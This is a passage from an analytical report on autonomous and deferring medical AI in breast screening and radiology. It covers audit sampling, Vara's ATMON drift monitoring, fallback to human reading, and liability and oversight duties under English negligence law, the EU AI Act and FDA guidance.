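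No single site can audit enough examinations quickly. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months. If the AI closed 57% of its examinations and radiologists audited 5% of those, the site would audit about 700 a year and take 25 years to reach 17,500. Vara says that German screening sites run more than 250,000 examinations a month on its platform. If all of them used the AI to close cases, the same 5% sample would reach 52,000 in about seven months. But pooling the results could hide a serious problem with one type of machine, so the programme would need to sample new or unusual equipment more heavily.

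Auditors miss cancers too. In the American experiment described earlier, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added to their ordinary caseload. If auditors missed the same share, finding 0.17 cancers per 1,000 would mean that about 0.25 were present. They might miss even more if they knew that the AI had already cleared every examination on their list, so the audit cases should be mixed, without labels, into ordinary work. An audit limited to the cases closest to the threshold, where errors are most likely, would miss the confident errors that Jones and colleagues describe.

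### A second opinion when the radiologist overrules the AI

Where clinicians still see every case, their disagreements with the AI provide another check. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that predicts, for each possible finding on a chest X-ray, whether the radiologist will disagree with the AI. If the system predicts disagreement about a serious finding, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. If it predicts disagreement about a less serious finding, it adds the finding to a list that the radiologist can use or ignore. Where it predicts agreement, it automatically adds the AI's positive findings to the report and leaves out the negative ones.

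A second reading takes place when the radiologist actually overrules the AI on a serious finding and another model rates the AI's answer as trustworthy. The prediction alone does not trigger one. The second radiologist answers a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without seeing either earlier answer.

The researchers estimated the workload using data from 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that already used an AI called DrAid. They compared their design with a simpler display that lists everything the AI has found.

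| Share of agreements wrongly predicted as disagreements | Share of serious disagreements sent for a second reading | Change in workload |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | −4.8% |
| 3% | 100% | +6.7% |
| 1% | 5% | −9.6% |
| 10% | 5% | +12.0% |

Second readings add little work because disagreement was rare, at about 5% or 6% for the average finding. False predictions of disagreement matter more because they interrupt radiologists with questions about findings that are usually absent.

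These figures are only a rough guide. Sanchez and colleagues simulated the disagreement model with random draws at chosen error rates rather than build it. They also estimated how long each step would take instead of timing radiologists. Part of the saving comes from assuming that radiologists will look less closely at findings the system adds automatically, which is also how automation bias could let errors through. One radiologist wrote more than 99% of the reports and could see DrAid's findings while writing. Some of the agreement may therefore come from following the AI, and neither the prediction nor the second reading would catch a mistake that the radiologist and DrAid had both made.

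The method also cannot check a case that an AI has closed, because there is no human answer to compare with the AI's. A programme could use predicted disagreement to choose some of the closed cases for audit. It should train the model that predicts disagreement on readings from a silent trial, since radiologists who have seen the AI's answer will disagree with it less often.

### Vara's monitoring system

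Vara calls the monitoring system behind its certificate ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. According to the company, ATMON tracks each site's operating point, changes in mammography hardware, software health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as a way to provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

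Some of these signals can reveal a problem much sooner than others. The table gives rough calculations for a site that screens 2,000 women a month, assuming that the figures vary from week to week only by chance. Vara does not list its daily signals, but the share of examinations that the AI rates normal is an obvious one to include.

| Change | Time before it would probably stand out |
|---|---|
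| New machine or software version | Immediately, if the software records it |
| Share rated normal rises from 57% to 65% | About a week |
| Cancer detection rate halves | About two months |
| Cancer detection rate falls by 10% | About four years |

Real figures vary more than this. In London, recall rates changed so much from week to week that the researchers warned drift would be hard to detect. ATMON could probably catch a faulty update that shifted most of a site's scores. It is much less likely to detect that the AI has started rating a few more cancers as normal, particularly if the overall share rated normal stays the same.

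Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019. But autonomous triage removes the human readings that gave the quickest evidence of missed cancers. The company also offers ATMON to customers that keep full human reading, and those sites could serve as a comparison. If radiologists there began to find more cancers among examinations the AI rated normal, Vara could warn the sites where no one reads such examinations.

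Independent evidence about ATMON is scarce. Reports on the certificate by The Next Web and MedTech Dive relay the company's description and cite no outside test. The company is also the source for the claim that regulators had recognised its monitoring when they approved the software as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). Vara's announcements do not give the limits that trigger a return to human reading or how often a site has crossed them. Outside researchers could test ATMON by sharpening a batch of past images, as Roschewitz and colleagues did to imitate a software update, and measuring how many examinations the AI closed before the system reacted.

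### Going back to full reading

A return to human reading works only if enough radiologists are available. Suppose the site with 2,000 examinations a month lets the AI clear 57% and has one radiologist read each of the others. That takes about 860 readings a month, or 16 hours at PRAIM's speeds. Full double reading takes 4,000 readings and about 56 hours. One site could probably find the extra 40 hours. But if a faulty update affected every site on a platform with 250,000 examinations a month, the sites would together need about 5,000 extra hours a month.

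A screening programme should therefore practise returning to full human review before it has to. It could switch the AI off at one site for a week without warning and measure how long women wait for their results. It should also decide in advance who can order the switch, including at night or when the vendor cannot be reached, and make sure the worklist still works without the AI.

Switching the AI off protects only women examined afterwards. If a fault went unnoticed for two months, the AI at this site would already have closed about 2,300 examinations. Vara's announcements describe no procedure for rereading these. Two radiologists could reread them in about 50 hours combined, starting with those from the affected machine. Meanwhile, the AI can continue to score new examinations silently, so the site can compare the scores with its radiologists' readings before letting the AI close examinations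 again.

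## Legal responsibility and required human oversight

The law may treat case routing and advice withholding differently. Suppose software closes a mammogram as normal, no radiologist reads it, and the woman has cancer. No clinician made a decision about the mammogram, so a claim would have to concern the software or the hospital's choice to rely on it. If software instead withholds its score for pneumonia and the doctor, deciding alone, misses the disease, a court can judge the doctor's decision by familiar standards.

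The table lists the most likely grounds for a claim against each party. Courts have not settled how most of these grounds would apply to a system that defers.

| | Cancer in an examination the AI closed | Pneumonia missed after the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Defective software, unclear instructions, poor monitoring | A notice that clinicians predictably misread |
| Hospital | Use outside the certificate or national rules, a badly set threshold, ignored warnings | Poor training, too few staff, a deferral that reached no one |
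| Clinician | Probably none, unless they oversaw the system or dismissed later symptoms | Care below the standard of a competent colleague |

### Ignoring the AI, following it, or hearing nothing from it

Negligence law differs between countries. Berz (2026) examines English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, provided that opinion is logically defensible. The patient must prove that the care fell short of this standard and that this probably caused the harm.

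Berz argues that doctors do not have to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average, since a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. A duty to follow it could arise only if regulators had approved the tool, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who then rejected the advice would need a more specific reason than general unease, for example that the patient was unlike those the tool was designed for.

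Following an endorsed tool is normally reasonable, even if the tool turns out to be wrong. But a doctor could still be negligent for using it outside its approved purpose, or for accepting a result that the patient's history and other tests contradict. Requiring doctors to understand the recommendation may protect patients less than Berz hopes. In the 2023 experiment, biased models misled clinicians even when they saw explanations that exposed the bias.

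A deferral gives the doctor no advice to follow or reject. A court would probably ask whether a competent doctor with the same information would have diagnosed the pneumonia, and the missing score would be a weak excuse if the doctor's training had covered what a missing score means. The manufacturer may have a harder case to defend. Clinicians in the Michigan experiment missed more treatments after a deferral than they had without AI, although tiredness may have contributed. If further studies confirm that the deferral notice causes misses, a manufacturer that keeps the same wording will struggle to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

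English negligence law fits poorly when software closes a mammogram without a radiologist reading it. Berz assumes that a clinician makes the final decision, and warns that radiologists remain responsible for what they miss even when a tool sorts their queue. That makes sense if the radiologist eventually reads every image, but not if the software removes some from the queue.

Proving that the unread mammogram caused harm could also be difficult. In AITIC, for 10 of the 11 cancers that the AI strategy left unread, apparently only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. If a court asked whether a single competent radiologist would have caught such a cancer, the odds would be close to even. The woman would also have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

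A claim against the manufacturer may not require proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects. It is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But one missed cancer does not prove a defect, because every screening method misses some. The woman would have a stronger case if the software had missed far more cancers than the manufacturer stated, or if a faulty update had shifted its scores.

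### What European law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

Most medical AI counts as high-risk. The label applies to any AI medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Next Web reports that Vara's autonomous triage software is in class IIb under the medical device rules, and devices in that class need such an assessment.

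However, Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed these duties by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent device rules can limit parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI in medical devices |
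| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed |

Systems already on the market in August 2028, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vara's software could therefore remain outside Article 14 for some time. But the company released three new versions of its AI models during PRAIM, which lasted less than two years. The software's exemption will depend largely on whether regulators consider a new model a significant change and whether a publicly funded screening programme counts as a public authority.

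Until then, most legal requirements come from the medical device rules, which already require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. Once both laws apply, manufacturers can handle them together. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, says they can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and device assessment.

During the negotiations, members of the European Parliament proposed covering medical devices through the device rules instead of applying the AI Act directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would then keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations. But Team-NB, which represents the organisations that assess medical devices, says in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that developers would have faced the same requirements,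 because lawmakers would have moved them into the device rules. The final law left medical devices directly under the AI Act. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would, however, make the device rules the main framework.

#### Can a system comply if no one reads the case?

Vara argues that the AI Act requires a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system without approving each result, and that Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, makes this possible. This interpretation is plausible, although the phrase does not appear in Article 14. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally check each match. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical diagnoses. Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and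 manufacturers can build some of it into the product.

The hardest requirement to meet is that overseers be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A radiologist cannot reverse a normal report without knowing that something is wrong with it. A programme could argue that its radiologists can reopen any closed examination, for instance when a woman reports a lump. It could also argue that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". A court might accept these arguments, or might decide that a more autonomous system needs closer checks than occasional reopening.

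Article 14 requires human oversight, so an automatic shutdown would not be enough by itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, hospitals must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's power to limit duplicate rules does not cover Article 26, so these duties will remain even if it relaxes Article 14 for some devices.

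#### National rules still require readers

A European certificate does not override national screening rules. Eisemann and colleagues note that the German programme still requires two independent radiologists. A unit that left examinations unread by radiologists would therefore break that rule, even if its software were certified. If the software then missed a cancer, the breach would probably be the strongest part of the woman's case. The UK's sign-off rule creates the same problem for software like ChestLink.

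### The American line between advice and a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals does not. It must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
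2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

Any software that reads mammograms, chest X-rays, skin photographs or retinal images fails the first condition, whether it decides alone or only advises. A sepsis alert like COMPOSER's would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind an urgent recommendation. The FDA gives software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as an example of a device, but its guidance sets no general cutoff for urgency.

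Language models are harder to classify under medical device rules. Software that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can fall outside regulation if the doctor can review the reasoning. The same software would be a device if it gave those suggestions directly to patients, as AMIE did in the Boston study.

The FDA defines automation bias more broadly than most of the studies in earlier sections, including errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them. Patients whom COMPOSER labels indeterminate face this risk. The FDA also recommends that software not regulated as a device alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This is close to a standard for deferral notices, although it is not binding and does not address software that is regulated as a device.

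The January revision was part of an effort to loosen the rules. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that the law did not require. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment first.

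#### Acting without a clinician

The FDA allows some devices, including IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease, to give a diagnosis that no specialist has reviewed. IDx-DR's task is narrow, and a patient whose images it cannot grade can see an eye specialist.

Federal mammography regulations require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so FDA authorisation alone would not let a hospital leave mammograms unread by a physician.

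Some hospital leaders want more freedom to replace clinicians with AI. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a conference, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI". This would require a change in regulation. The chief executive said it would bring major savings and that AI is now better than humans at spotting breast cancer.

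Even if that is true, it does not show how safe it would be to replace radiologists with AI. The gains in AITIC and MASAI came from radiologists working with AI. American hospitals also usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so removing one would leave none, whereas a European programme would go from two to one.

States can add their own requirements. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. The law seems to be written for cases that all involve a practitioner, which would be hard to reconcile with software that issues reports without one. State law also governs most malpractice claims, and courts generally compare a clinician's conduct with that of a reasonably careful colleague, much as English courts do.

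### What a deferral should leave on file

Article 26 will require hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for screening, because a cancer that the software wrongly cleared may not appear for two or three years, and by then the log showing the score and threshold could be gone. A programme should keep these records at least until it has the results of the woman's next screening.

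Gaps in the record can weaken a hospital's case in court. Berz describes English cases in which judges drew conclusions against a party that had failed to create or keep evidence, particularly where it had a duty to do so. An AI's error does not prove negligence, but a court may resolve doubts against a hospital that cannot show what the AI produced or how the doctor responded.

For a deferred case, a useful record would include:

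- the software version, the threshold and the reason for the deferral
- what the clinician's screen showed, including the wording of any notice
- who received the case, and when they opened it
- what the clinician decided and why

When software withholds advice, it may still have calculated a score that could be used as evidence against the hospital. Suppose the hidden score for pneumonia was 85 out of 100. The patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital had a warning and suppressed it. The hospital could reply that scores of this kind are often wrong and make doctors' decisions worse, but it would need test results to support that. It should keep the hidden score along with proof that the doctor never saw it, because a court might otherwise judge the doctor as if they had ignored a warning.

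Hospitals also need records of the oversight itself. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation needs more than an organisational chart and should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what triggers their intervention and where they escalate a problem. In a programme with case routing, this means naming the person who can switch the AI off and recording each time they do it.

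### What patients are told

The AI Act gives most patients little right to know how AI is used in their care. Hospitals must tell patients that a high-risk AI is helping to make decisions about them only if the system appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The right to an explanation, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, has the same limit. Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general, so a woman whose mammogram no human read would probably have neither right under the AI Act.

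Data protection law may help her more. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already provides a right to an explanation, which takes precedence over the one in the AI Act. This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A mammogram result that software issues without a doctor could qualify, but a diagnosis that a doctor makes after a deferral would not. It is unclear whether a normal result has a significant enough effect, because most women who receive one are healthy and lose nothing, but a woman whose result is wrong could die.

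In English law, the question is one of consent. Berz argues that patients should know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis, especially where it largely replaces professional judgement, and should be told about any known weakness that affects them. By that reasoning, a programme whose AI missed more cancers on one make of machine, as in the Swiss study, might have to tell the women screened on that make. Berz thinks the duty may not arise if researchers have not tested the AI on a group of patients. Patients with darker skin might therefore not be told about the lack of evidence on DERM, even though NICE thought it serious enough to require a human check.

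A screening programme could go further than the law requires at little cost. In the invitation, it could explain that software may report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, and how to ask for a radiologist. In the result letter, it could add that a woman who notices a lump should see a doctor whatever the software found.

### Should a person have to review every case?

Mandatory review gives the patient an identifiable person responsible for the decision. It also catches some errors. Human checks found cancers among the lesions DERM had rated benign and the mammograms PRAIM's software had rated normal. These results contradict a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, which claims there is no evidence that such oversight works.

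A reviewer can be responsible for errors that they had little chance of catching. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or one in about 63 hours of reading at the study's speed. A radiologist who missed that cancer would be an obvious target for a claim because they had signed the report. Reviewing a language model's work is no easier. AMIE's reviewers approved many messages that other physicians thought needed better editing.

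*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the EU's draft AI Act for giving little emphasis to overseers' responsibilities. The final text lists what overseers must be able to do, but sets no limit on how many cases one person can review or how quickly. A hospital could therefore assign a radiologist hundreds of AI-cleared examinations a day and still claim human oversight.

The case for requiring human review is much stronger where review finds many errors. The human check of DERM's results found about one cancer in every 78 lesions, so a rule requiring it seems easy to defend. For mammograms that an AI rates clearly normal, auditing a large random sample might be a better use of radiologists' time than reading every one, but then no individual would be responsible for the examinations outside the sample. Lawmakers would have to make the hospital or the manufacturer responsible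 for those before removing the radiologist.

Berz suggests that when no one can establish who was at fault, a no-fault scheme could compensate patients in a defined area of medicine. Breast screening would suit this fairly well because programmes already record which cancers appear after a normal result. The scheme would still need a rule for which of these cancers qualify, because radiologists miss some too. For example, it could compensate a woman if a panel of radiologists, reviewing her original images without knowing the outcome, would have recalled her.
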